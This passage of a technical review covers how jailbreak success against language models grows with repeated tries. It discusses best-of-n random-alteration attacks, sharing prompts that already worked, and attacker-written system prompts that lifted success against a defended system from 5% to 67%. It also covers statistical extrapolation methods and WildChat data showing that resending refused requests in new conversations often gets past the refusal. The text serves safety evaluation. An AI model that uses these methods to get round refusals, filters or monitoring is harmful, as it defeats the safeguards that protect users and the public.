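For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, repeating each request unchanged 500 times raised the number that got a harmful answer from one to about four, while altering the requests raised it to about 90. Random variation in the output mattered more for GPT-4o, but still accounted for well under half of the attack's success.

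The tests at temperature 0 support the same reading. Repeating an unaltered request 500 times at that setting gained almost nothing, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro. But the attack still worked at temperature 0 when the program altered the requests. Over 10,000 tries, its success rate on Claude 3 Opus was only 0.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1. The drop was largest on Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 27.7 points, more than half of the 49.7% success rate at temperature 1.

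Hughes and colleagues took the altered prompts that had succeeded and sent each one another 100 times at temperature 1. On average, the same prompt produced a harmful response 46.0% of the time for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24.3% for GPT-4o and 14.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These rates come from new samples, so the first lucky success doesn't inflate them. The attack had found wordings that were far more likely to work than the original request, but they still failed more often than not. At temperature 0, most prompts worked either nearly every time or hardly ever.

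Each alteration therefore gives the attacker a new θ, the chance that any one response to that version of the request succeeds. Biroli measured this directly by drawing 300 responses to each of 100 altered versions of a request, for up to 400 requests per model. A linear readout of the model's internal state, taken before it wrote anything, explained 69% of the variation in success between versions of the same request (on a logarithmic scale), so much of the outcome is settled by then.

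Biroli's fitted model also gives a rough idea of when to repeat a version and when to try a new one. The first few extra responses to one version help about as much as the same number of new versions. The benefit of repeating falls off at around 6 responses per version for Qwen2.5-3B and around 15 for Gemma-2-9B, since the attacker is then mostly repeating wordings that have little chance of working. These results are weak evidence of how safe the models are, because Biroli tuned the strength of the alterations until the models failed at a typical rate of 1% to 5%.

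### What newer models do

Newer models seem to resist random alterations much better. *Fair ASR* (2026) compares several attacks on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, allowing each attack 20 calls to the model per request. Best-of-n succeeded on an average of 7.0% of requests. That's well below the rates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 50 tries, although this test used different requests and fewer tries. Three other attacks in the same test averaged between 35.0% and 70.3%, so the low figure for best-of-n doesn't mean that the models were hard to attack.

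Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found a similar gap with 7,826 harmful requests and three recent Anthropic models. Franco counted a response as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Trying six fixed alterations of each request, almost 47,000 attempts per model, produced 80 harmful responses from Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 from Claude Fable 5. Within six tries, therefore, at most 1.0% of the requests got a harmful response from Opus 4.8, and at most 0.2% got one from Fable 5.

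Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker revised the request after reading the model's reply. The most effective attack of this kind succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. For both Fable models, a little over half of the apparent successes came in the first of up to three rounds. An attacker who can learn from refusals may therefore need far fewer tries than one who alters the request blindly.

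Newer versions aren't always safer. On the two attacks Franco ran against all three models, Fable 5.1 failed in 8.2% of attempts and its predecessor, Fable 5, in 2.7%. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which could explain part of the difference.

Neither study made close to 10,000 random alterations of each request. A success rate of 7% within 20 tries is compatible with a wide range of rates at 10,000, depending on how the risk is spread across requests. The results show that success rates after a small number of tries have fallen, but nobody yet knows how far the 89% would fall on a current model.

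### Rankings that reverse with more tries

Which of two attacks is stronger can depend on how many tries each gets. Suppose attack A always works on 40% of requests and never on the rest, while attack B has a 10% chance of working on each try, whatever the request. On the first try, A succeeds on 40% of requests and B on 10%. A stays at 40% with more tries, but B reaches 41% within five tries and 79% within 15.

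In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the more successful of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini depended on the number of tries. On one try, randomly altered requests succeeded less often than an attack called ADV-LLM, but they had overtaken it by the 15th. After 1,000 tries, random alteration had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%. A second judge gave lower figures but a similar gap. Against Llama-3.1-8B, however, ADV-LLM was still ahead after 1,000 tries, at 100% to 97.6%.

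The results of *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) show another reversal, in attack success rates averaged over six models. With a single try, an attack called DSN slightly outperformed one called Adaptive, 47.3% to 46.2%. With the maximum number of tries, Adaptive led 59.2% to 54.8%. Much of that change came from Claude Sonnet 4, where extra tries raised Adaptive's success rate from 11.9% to 44.0% but DSN's only from 1.7% to 2.0%. A test with one try per request would have missed most of Adaptive's successes against that model.

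Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna-7B, an older open model, by changing how many responses each could use. An attack called DeepInception succeeded on 32% of 50 requests with one response each, while a rewriting attack that could use up to 25 responses succeeded on 64%. When each attack could use at most five responses, DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. This limit also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

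DeepInception's success rate rose from 32% with one try to 66% with five. If every request had the same 32% chance of success on each try, the rate would have risen to 85%.

The safety ranking of two models can also reverse as the number of tries grows. In Angell and colleagues' test of unaltered requests, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first but less safe after about 1,000 samples per request. On these results, a company whose users might regenerate a few times could reasonably prefer Llama-3.1-8B, while one worried about automated attacks would prefer Qwen2.5-7B. Anyone claiming that one model is safer than another therefore needs to give the number of tries.

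### What an attack figure says about ordinary users

The 10,000-try results are close to irrelevant for someone retrying by hand. That many tries would take about 56 hours at 20 seconds each, or nearly eight days without sleep under the ChatGPT allowance of 160 messages every three hours. The 50-try results are closer to what a very determined person might do, but they're also the ones that the shuffling inflates.

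Ordinary users also don't alter their requests the way these programs do. For users who only press regenerate, the test with unaltered requests is a better guide. It implied success rates of 2.5% to 19% within 500 tries, and the rates over five tries would be lower. Success rates are harder to estimate for people who reword a request, because they choose their changes deliberately and can learn from the refusal. Franco's results suggest that a few well-chosen revisions can be more effective than many random ones, although another model made the revisions in those tests.

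Cost does little to stop someone who can write a short program. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of 100 tries, including the judge, at $8.66 for GPT-4o and $13.52 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For 10,000 tries, the costs were $866 and $1,352. For the cheapest models, the judge accounted for about 95% of the cost, and an attacker could use a cheaper judge.

The bigger difference may be the protection around the model. Hughes and colleagues turned off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that anyone trying to misuse the model would do the same. That's fair for a developer who can change the setting, but someone using a consumer app usually can't. Franco didn't include output filters or account monitoring, and notes that both would reduce the attacks' success in practice.

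The success rate of a best-of-n attack can depend heavily on whether the attacker can set the system prompt. Hughes and colleagues attacked Cygnet, a commercial system with extra defences, making up to 6,000 tries per request. The ordinary attack succeeded on 5% of requests, but after they wrote a special system prompt, it succeeded on 67%. The 5% figure is more relevant to a user of a finished chatbot, who normally can't set the system prompt, though a developer often can.

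Account monitoring makes repeated tries less likely to succeed, because any failed try may get the account suspended. Suppose each try has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and each failure has a 1% chance of getting the account suspended. Without monitoring, a thousand tries would succeed 63% of the time. With monitoring, the chance of succeeding before suspension is at most about 9%, however many tries the person planned to make. The suspension rate in this example is invented, and companies don't publish the real ones. An attacker can also open new accounts, so monitoring is likely to do more against casual misuse than against an organised attempt.

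Feng and colleagues argue that success within a large number of tries is a better measure of real risk than success on a single try. Attackers can automate thousands of tries in parallel, and they need only one harmful answer. Even if very few users do this, they can pass the answer to others, who then don't need to ask the model.

The resending results strengthen this argument. If an attacker shares a prompt that works a quarter or nearly half of the time, someone with no technical skill may need only a few tries to make it work. Ordinary users then gain part of the attacker's advantage, at least until the company blocks the prompt or changes the model.

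The argument has limits, because the attacker still has to recognise a useful answer. Hughes and colleagues counted incomplete answers as successes, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that a high attack success rate isn't evidence that anyone came to harm. The argument also applies much better to some harms than to others. One success may be enough for someone who wants instructions for a weapon, but a person in distress who asks a chatbot about self-harm won't write a program to send 10,000 altered versions of the question. For that person, the chatbot's failure rate over a handful of tries in their own words matters far more than any best-of-n result.

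## Estimating failure at more tries than were run

A test that draws 100 responses to each request can measure failure within 100 tries, but someone worried about automated retrying may need the figure for 1,000. This requires estimating how many of the requests that produced nothing harmful in the first 100 tries would produce something harmful in the next 900. The estimate can work well for a model that fails often, but for one that rarely fails, a range is usually safer than a single figure.

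### Up to the number of tries in the test

If c of the n responses to a request were harmful, the evaluator can use the earlier counting formula, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), for any k up to n. In the example with 2 harmful responses among 100, the estimated chance of at least one harmful response in ten tries is 1 − (90 × 89) / (100 × 99), or 19.1%.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment would equal the true chance. This is because k responses picked at random from n independent ones are also independent, so they're all harmless with probability (1 − θ)^k. Putting the observed rate of 2% into the fixed-chance formula instead gives 18.3%. That shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average, and the gap widens as k grows. At 50 tries, it gives 63.6%, while the unbiased estimator gives 75.3%.

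An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, show how the noise depends on k. By their formulas, if θ is 1% and n is 100, the estimate for a single try is typically off by about one percentage point. The estimate for 100 tries is 100% if any of the responses was harmful and 0% otherwise. Averaging over 300 such requests reduces the typical error to about 3 points, so the estimate for a whole benchmark can be good even when the estimates for single requests are too noisy to use.

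Beyond k = n the formula has no meaning, because nobody can pick 1,000 responses out of 100.

### Requests with no harmful responses

If all 100 responses to a request are harmless, the estimator gives zero for every k. The true chance may not be zero, though. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of θ at which a run this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

θ (upper bound) = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

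When all n responses to a request are harmless, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate per try is approximately 3/n. For n = 100, the exact bound is 2.95%. At that rate, someone who tries ten times would have about a 26% chance of getting at least one harmful response, so a hundred harmless responses in a row can't rule out a risk that high. To get the ten-try bound below 1%, the evaluator would need about 3,000 harmless responses in a row to that request.

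Pooling the requests bounds only their average failure rate, and the rate for a single request can be much higher. If 300 requests get 100 harmless responses each, the 30,000 responses put the average rate below 0.01%. One request with a 3% chance of failure and 299 with none would average 0.01%.

### Why the average rate gives the wrong answer

The table compares two hypothetical benchmarks with the same average failure rate of 1% per response. In the first, every request has a 1% chance of producing a failure, while in the second the chance varies widely from request to request.

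| Tries | Every request at 1% | Chances follow Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 21.7% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 37.3% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 50.2% |

The Beta distribution is a standard family of curves for a quantity θ between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, an average of α / (α + β), and a density proportional to θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1). When α is below 1, the density rises steeply as θ approaches zero. Under Beta(0.1, 9.9), half of the requests have a chance of a harmful response below about 1 in 16,000. The 6% of requests with a chance above 5% would produce about two-thirds of the harmful responses.

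The risky requests fail early, and each request counts only once, so any later rise must come from requests with very small chances of failing, which statisticians call the lower tail of the distribution. As a rough guide, a request has probably failed within k tries if its θ is above 1/k, so failure within 1,000 tries depends on how many requests are below 1 in 1,000. Kazdan and colleagues point out that by then it makes almost no difference whether a risky request has a 25% or 75% chance of failing on each try. A short test measures the lower tail badly, even though it measures the risky requests well.

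When requests differ in their chance of failing on each try, putting the average chance into the fixed-chance formula always overstates the share that fail within several tries. It can also badly understate the danger of a particular request. With an average of 1%, the formula gives a 9.6% chance of a harmful response within ten tries, but a request with a 5% chance per try would produce one 40% of the time.

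### Extrapolating from 100 tries to 1,000

Feng and colleagues built SABER (Scaling-Aware Best-of-N Estimation of Risk) to estimate the lower tail from a short test. They developed it for attacks, so θ here is the chance that one run of the attack, including any random changes to the wording, succeeds on a given request. The same mathematics works for plain regeneration.

The evaluator first draws n responses to each request and counts the harmful ones. The next step is to fit a Beta distribution to those counts. If a request's θ comes from Beta(α, β), the probability of seeing c harmful responses among n follows the Beta-binomial distribution:

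P(c) = C(n, c) × B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, a standard function that software can calculate. A computer searches for the α and β that make all of the observed counts most probable. Fitting the counts is better than fitting the observed percentages, because a request with 0 harmful responses in 100 may have a θ of 1 in 200 or 1 in a million, and the Beta-binomial formula allows for both.

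From the fitted values, failure within k tries for large k is approximately

1 − C·k^(−α)

Here C is the constant Γ(α + β) / Γ(β), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For Beta(0.1, 9.9), C is 1.25 and the law gives 21.0% at 100 tries, close to the exact 21.7%.

The version that Feng and colleagues prefer doesn't need C. It starts from the measured failure rate within n tries, F(n), and uses α only to extend it:

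F(k) ≈ 1 − (1 − F(n)) × (n/k)^α

In a test of the ADV-LLM attack, GPT-4.1-mini failed on about 63.4% of requests within 100 tries, leaving 36.6%. The fitted α was 0.16, so ten times as many tries should multiply the remaining share by (1/10)^0.16, or 0.69. That leaves 25.3% and predicts failure on 74.7% of requests within 1,000 tries. The measured figure was 75.2%.

Under Feng and colleagues' formula, a small α therefore means that risk grows slowly, although they write at one point that it grows rapidly. With α = 1, the same tenfold increase would have removed 90% of the remaining requests.

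They tested SABER on twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, using 10,000 real runs per request to find the true figures. These four used the same judge, and the predicted figures are averages over five repetitions:

| Attack and model | Failure within about 100 tries | Predicted for 1,000 | Observed at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | 63.4% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| Random alteration, GPT-4.1-mini | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
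| Random alteration, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5% | 96.4% | 98.7% |

The abstract gives an average error of 1.66 percentage points at 1,000 tries, against 12.04 for a simple baseline. The introduction gives 1.25 for what seems to be the same test, and the discussion of a graph gives 1.8 against 9.4. The twelve published results average to 1.66, so that is the best-supported figure.

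The comparison makes SABER look slightly better than it should, because the baseline barely extrapolates. The baseline puts each request's observed rate into the fixed-chance formula, so it predicts that a request with no harmful responses in 100 tries will never fail, and that one with a single harmful response is almost certain to fail within 1,000. Its forecast for 1,000 tries is in effect the measured result for 100, which is where the second column of the table comes from. Still, SABER's error of under two points is good for a tenfold extrapolation.

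SABER's predictions were too low in nine of the twelve cases and too high in two, and underestimating failure is the worse error in a safety test. The largest miss was a prediction of 82.5% where the real figure was 88.6%. The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine cases. Where it fit worst, too many requests almost never or almost always failed. Feng and colleagues have released the method as an open-source Python package that also gives confidence intervals. These intervals account for a limited sample but not for a distribution of the wrong shape.

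Kazdan and colleagues had already used a Beta-binomial fit for the same purpose, but they allocated tries differently. Their procedure always sends the next try to the request with the fewest successes so far, and breaks ties in favor of the one with the fewest tries. As a result, more tries go to the requests least likely to succeed. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and on mathematics and coding problems, their forecasts came closer to the results of 10,000 tries than earlier methods did. They had trouble separating the benefit of the sampling rule from that of the better fit, except on simulated data.

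### Where the power law comes from

SABER is based on a power law, in which each tenfold increase in tries multiplies the share of requests that have not yet produced a harmful response by the same factor. This seems odd at first, because for any single request the chance of no harmful response in k tries is (1 − θ)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain how exponential declines for single requests produce a power law across many requests.

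After k tries, the requests that haven't failed are mostly those with θ below about 1/k. Suppose the share of requests with θ below x is proportional to x^b when x is small. The share that hasn't failed is then roughly proportional to (1/k)^b, a power law with exponent b. Each request's chance of not having failed still falls exponentially with k, but as k increases, progressively harder requests start to fail. For a Beta distribution, b equals α, which gives the law that Feng and colleagues use.

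Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a pile-up of this kind near zero produces a power law, and that a power law can't arise without one. They checked this on the best-of-n data that Hughes and colleagues had collected for 159 HarmBench requests. Individual requests followed exponential curves on every model, while the averages across requests followed power laws on every model except Llama 3 8B. The attack had succeeded on every request to that model within the allowed number of tries, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average down.

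This explains why the simplest way to extrapolate, drawing a straight line through the early results on logarithmic scales, can give badly wrong estimates. The early part of the curve may not yet follow the power law. Suppose, as an invented example, that the share of requests that haven't failed after k tries is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. A line through the values for 1 and 10 tries predicts that 0.5% will remain after 1,000 tries, but the true figure is 5%, because the second term falls far more slowly. Kazdan and colleagues also point out that the points on such a graph all come from the same responses and have different amounts of noise, which breaks two assumptions of ordinary line fitting. In their tests, the lines sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

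Real users' requests may not have this structure. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that it arises partly because benchmark designers choose tasks with a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to data that show a neat pattern.

### What a short test can't settle

A test that draws only a few responses to each request can't reveal the whole lower tail, even with an unlimited number of requests. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n tries per request determine the averages of θ, θ², and so on up to θ^n, and nothing else about how θ varies. Failure within k tries depends on powers up to θ^k, so when k is larger than n, two benchmarks can usually produce the same counts in the test but different failure rates within k tries.

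They measured the resulting uncertainty on existing data with 10,000 tries at each mathematics or coding problem, counting a correct answer as a success. For Llama-3-70B on the MATH benchmark, 3.1% of the problems were still unsolved after 1,000 tries. Even with no sampling noise, counts from 16 tries per problem would have been compatible with an unsolved share anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6%. The upper limit is more than 2,600 times the lower one, compared with only 1.5 times for a set of harder coding problems. With 64 tries per problem, the range for MATH narrowed to between 3.1% and 3.2%, so a moderately longer test can remove most of the ambiguity.

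Singh and Singh also tried Beta-binomial forecasts from 64 tries. In one case the forecast for the unsolved share was more than 85 times too low, because there was a single very hard problem among easy ones and no Beta distribution has that shape. In a safety test, though, an unsolved problem corresponds to a request that stays safe, so the forecast is equivalent to predicting that 99.999% of requests fail within 1,000 tries. The true figure is about 99.8%, and the difference wouldn't change anyone's decision. In the other three cases the forecasts missed by 1 to 4 percentage points, similar to the errors Feng and colleagues found.

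The more serious gap is the lack of evidence about models that rarely fail. In all twelve of SABER's tests, the attack succeeded on more than 70% of requests within 1,000 tries. An average error of 1.66 percentage points is small compared with those rates, but it would be larger than the entire failure rate of a model that fails on 1% of requests. Nobody has shown that the relative error stays small for such a model.

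For safer models, Singh and Singh provide a bound that needs no Beta distribution. If a share F(n) of requests fails within n tries, then for any larger k, failure within k tries must lie between

F(n) and 1 − (1 − F(n))^(k/n)

If 1% of requests fail within 100 tries, between 1% and 9.6% fail within 1,000. The lower figure holds if no more requests fail after the first 100 tries, and the upper figure holds if every request has the same chance of failing on each try. If 63.4% fail within 100 tries, the range runs from 63.4% to nearly 100%, which is too wide to be very useful. The bound is therefore most useful when few requests fail within 100 tries, and SABER has been tested least in those cases.

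The evaluator also has to allow for sampling error in F(n). Suppose the test tries each of 100 requests 100 times and all 10,000 responses are harmless. At 95% confidence, up to 3% of requests of that kind could still fail within 100 tries, and up to 26% within 1,000.

This affects how to divide a fixed number of draws between requests and repeated tries. In simulations with 10,000 draws in total, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about 10 draws for each of 1,000 requests. That split works well if the requests' chances of failure follow a Beta distribution. Without that assumption, adding requests only makes the estimates for up to 10 tries more precise, and the evaluator has to draw more responses per request to learn about larger k. Running a smaller set of requests to a few hundred tries each would show whether the extrapolation works for the model being tested.

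### Making rare responses common

All of these methods work poorly for requests whose θ is tiny, because the evaluator sees no harmful responses to count. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that if each response has a chance μ of being harmful, plain sampling needs about 1/μ responses to produce one that is harmful. Importance sampling reduces that number by drawing from a different model and correcting for the difference between the two models.

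Angell and colleagues made a less safe version of each model by adjusting its internal activity so that it refused less often. They drew responses from that version and gave each one a weight, equal to the probability that the original model would write exactly that response divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the harmful responses, divided by the total number of responses:

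θ ≈ (1/m) × Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

where m is the number of responses, p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of response x under the original and unsafe versions, and h(x) is 1 if the judge labels it harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the only harmful reply to a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance under the original model and a 1 in 5 chance under the unsafe version. Its weight is 0.0001 / 0.2, or 0.0005. About 100 of 500 responses from the unsafe version would be harmful, so the estimate for the original model would be about 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the 500 responses came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

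Real models can write a harmful answer in many ways, each with its own weight. If the unsafe version is too different from the original, most of its answers are ones the original would almost never write, and the estimate depends on a few responses with very large weights. Angell and colleagues limited this by blending the two models' token probabilities and by switching to the original after the first part of a reply. They chose the settings using 10% of the requests. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate chances of around 1 in 10,000.

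The evidence is weaker for smaller chances. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request and left out requests for which none of those samples was harmful. Estimates as small as the 5 in a trillion they report for one request are therefore extrapolations that direct sampling has not checked. Importance sampling did correctly identify risky wordings. On 100 requests to Llama-3.1-8B, 100 plain samples per wording produced at least one harmful response for 11% of the original wordings, but for 61% of the paraphrases it had rated riskiest.

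Changing a model's internal activity requires access to its weights, so the developer of a closed commercial model can use this method but an outside evaluator can't. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model instead of building a second one, and periodically shift effort towards partly written replies that look more likely to end in the rare event. Those replies are hard to identify. *Iterative Unalignment* points out that a perfect score for a partial reply would be its chance of eventually reaching the event, but at the start of a reply that chance is the number the evaluator is trying to find. It therefore uses a rougher signal to guide the search and keeps that signal separate from the definition of the event.

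### Forecasting the riskiest of many new requests

A company preparing to release a model also has to extrapolate from the requests it tested, because users will send far more requests than any benchmark contains, and some will be riskier than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, to estimate how risky the riskiest requests will be.

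The method measures θ for every request in an evaluation set but uses only the ten highest values. The theory suggests that, far enough into the upper tail, −log θ for the riskiest request in n falls as a power of n. The method therefore fits a straight line to the ten values after taking logarithms twice, then extends it. In an invented example, θ is 10^−6 for the riskiest request in 100 and 10^−4 for the riskiest in 1,000. Here −log₁₀ θ fell by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in n. That gives a θ of 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, for the riskiest request in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

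Jones and colleagues tested this on generated requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, the forecast missed by a factor of about 50 on average. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest.

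Those figures mostly measure stand-ins for harm. To save computation, Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is much smaller than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled real responses to 10,000 requests and checked for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5, and were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest request would have more than a 50% chance of producing the keyword. That's encouraging, though a keyword is a poor test of harm and the range of risks was narrower.

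Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast with their importance-sampling estimates. They randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests to an evaluation group and used the other 70% to represent later use. The first group predicted the worst cases in the second well. But the requests were paraphrases of only 309 originals, with 25 versions of each, so most requests in the second group would have had other versions of the same original in the evaluation group, making this an easier test than one with entirely new requests.

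### What breaks the estimates

Under a Beta distribution, no request has a θ of exactly zero, so the predicted failure rate always climbs towards 100% as tries increase. A filter that blocks the same text every time breaks that assumption. Suppose half of the requests never fail and the rest have a 5% chance of failing per try. About 49.7% of all requests fail within 100 tries and 50% within 1,000. A Beta distribution with the same average θ and the same share of requests with no failures in 100 tries has an α of about 0.3, and SABER's anchored formula would predict 75% failure at 1,000 tries. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a separate share of requests that never fail, which puts a ceiling on the curve. That share is hard to estimate, because a request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing per try also has a 99% chance of no failures in 100 tries. Logs that show which refusals came from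 a filter would help more than fitting a better curve.

The fitted α and β describe one set of requests, and Jones and colleagues assume that the evaluation requests and later ones come from the same distribution. The estimate can be wrong if real use has a different mix. Suppose one type of request fails within ten tries 40% of the time and another 1% of the time. A benchmark with equal numbers of each gives an average failure rate of 20.5%, but if the risky type makes up only 2% of real use, the rate is 1.8%. Estimating each type separately and weighting by real use fixes this, as long as the requests within each type resemble real ones. Importance sampling avoids the problem for a single request, but the problem returns when the evaluator averages results across requests. Attackers make the mismatch worse because they change their requests in response to what works.

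Estimates from separate draws, including the simple formula for repeated tries, are no longer valid if a user resends a request below the refusal, because earlier tries can then affect later ones. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods that learn from earlier tries. For these cases, the evaluator has to run whole sequences of k tries and count those with at least one harmful response. Tries can also be dependent because of a hidden shared cause. Suppose a company serves half of its users a model with a 20% chance of a harmful response to some request, and the other half a model with no chance. The average is 10%, so the fixed-chance formula gives 65% within ten tries. The true share of users who get a harmful response within ten tries is 45%, because half of them can never get one. An evaluator could detect the difference by spreading draws over several accounts and days and recording which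 account each draw came from.

**Judge error.** False positives distort the estimate most, because they make requests that rarely fail look more likely to fail. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, every request appears to have at least a 0.1% chance of failure per try. SABER's low forecasting error doesn't rule out this problem, because Feng and colleagues used the same judge for the forecast and for the measured rate it was checked against. For random alteration on GPT-4.1-mini, their two judges gave failure rates of 92.6% and 88.6% at 1,000 tries, a larger gap than the average forecasting error.

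Importance sampling is even more sensitive to wrongly flagged responses. The original model is more likely than the unsafe version to write a plain refusal, so refusals have weights above 1. If the true chance of failure is 1 in 10,000, one wrongly flagged refusal among 500 responses would add at least 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, or 20 times the true chance. In an extreme-value forecast, one such mistake can put a safe request among the ten used to fit the line. Sampling noise also inflates the ten highest estimates, which is the same selection problem as in Jordan's data. Drawing fresh responses to those ten requests before fitting the line would remove most of that bias.

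Missed harmful responses have less effect on a long extrapolation than on a result with no observed failures. If a judge catches only half of the harmful responses, the effect on the extrapolation is roughly the same as halving the number of tries, which raises the apparent share of safe requests by about 12% when α is 0.16. If the same judge finds 0 harmful responses in 100 tries, the chance of one could still be almost 6% per try, and the upper bound for ten tries rises from 26% to 46%.

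## Measuring how often people try again after a refusal

A safety test can measure how often a model fails within ten tries, but not how many people make ten tries. To find that out, a provider needs the retry distribution, which shows how many tries different users make before they succeed or give up. Almost nobody has published one. The best public evidence comes from people who asked ChatGPT for stories, often sexual ones. When some of them sent a refused request again word for word, they got past the refusal about a third of the time.

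### Linking prompts across conversations

Deshmukh and colleagues studied WildChat, a public collection of 4.8 million conversations. Its users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Deshmukh's team kept English prompts of at least 20 words and used a language model to pick out the requests for stories, which left 275,635 prompts.

To find prompts that were versions of the same request, they then split the first 300 tokens of each prompt into overlapping sequences of three, and linked two prompts if at least half of all the sequences in the pair appeared in both. Small edits easily pass this test. Changing one token in the middle of a 100-token prompt still leaves the two versions with 94% of their sequences in common. Within each group, they attached every prompt to the most similar earlier one, which they call its parent. This produced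 24,291 branching "edit trees". Two of the researchers checked 100 pairs of prompts by hand and agreed with the grouping every time.

The median tree had 3 prompts and the largest had 1,811. These figures exclude requests that users never repeated, since a tree needs at least two prompts. About 70,000 prompts had no match, so roughly three-quarters of the distinct requests appeared only once. But users repeated the rest so often that the trees contained three-quarters of all prompts. An average over prompts therefore mostly describes repeated requests.

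Since 94.2% of the links connected different conversations, a provider that looks for retries only within a conversation would miss nearly all repeats of this kind. The figure is probably too high for retries in general, because the 20-word minimum removes messages such as "try again" and the researchers excluded follow-up requests to revise a story the model had just written.

### What users did after a refusal

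Deshmukh and colleagues used an automatic classifier called WildGuard to find refusals. By its labels, the models refused about 23% of explicit story prompts and 1.9% of the others. A prompt counted as a resend if the user sent essentially the same text again within two hours. Among sensitive prompts, 17% of those that followed a refusal were resends, compared with 8% of those that followed an answer.

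Both percentages come from comparing each person's behavior after refusals with the same person's behavior after answers, so someone who habitually sends everything twice can't create the difference. The researchers also balanced the trees so that a few huge ones wouldn't dominate the result. The 8% rate after answers is a useful baseline because people also resend prompts for other reasons, such as to get another version of a story they liked. If that habit carries over to refusals, it could account for nearly half of the 17%.

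The 17% covers only prompts sent after a refusal, so it isn't the chance that a person tries again after one. Leaving out users who gave up and left makes it too high an estimate of that chance, while not counting reworded requests as retries pushes it down. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

For the average user, WildGuard found no refusal in the new response for about 36% of the resends. This isn't a rate of harmful responses, because the model may have written a tame story or the first refusal may have been a mistake.

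The size of a tree is a poor measure of how hard someone tried to get past a refusal. Among people who wrote both explicit and non-explicit stories, explicit trees were 1.78 times as large as the others, and still 1.54 times as large among trees without any refusals. People seem to come back mainly because they want more of the same. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026), an earlier study of WildChat, describes a user who began nearly the same story thousands of times over several months.

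Deshmukh and colleagues also looked for jailbreaks, instructions meant to override a model's restrictions. In 83.1% of the trees that contained one, the first jailbreak was in the opening prompt, which they interpret as a sign that people use jailbreaks from the start and not in reaction to a refusal. Their method may overstate that percentage, because a user who pastes a long jailbreak in front of a refused request changes most of the first 300 tokens. The new prompt may no longer match the old one, in which case it would start a new tree.

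### Why new conversations worked better

Some users sent refused sensitive prompts again both in the same conversation and in new ones. Among these users, 28% of the repeated prompts in new conversations were not refused, compared with 7% in the same conversation. This comparison is again within users, so the difference can't be explained simply by people who open new chats making milder requests.

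The obvious explanation is that an earlier refusal makes another more likely, and it stays in the context only if the user retries in the same conversation. Users who opened a new conversation may also have switched models, since WildChat offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as separate chatbots during its first year.

The order in which people try the two kinds of resend could produce a gap even if neither explanation were true. Suppose every resend has a 20% chance of working, whether in the same conversation or a new one, and each user resends in the same conversation first and opens a new one only if that fails. Users who succeed at once never try a new conversation, so the comparison excludes them. The remaining users have a success rate of 0% in the same conversation and 20% in a new one. Real users don't all behave this way, and those with many requests would weaken the effect, but comparing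 within users doesn't remove it. This selection may also explain why both rates are below the overall 36%, since people who tried both ways had often failed already.

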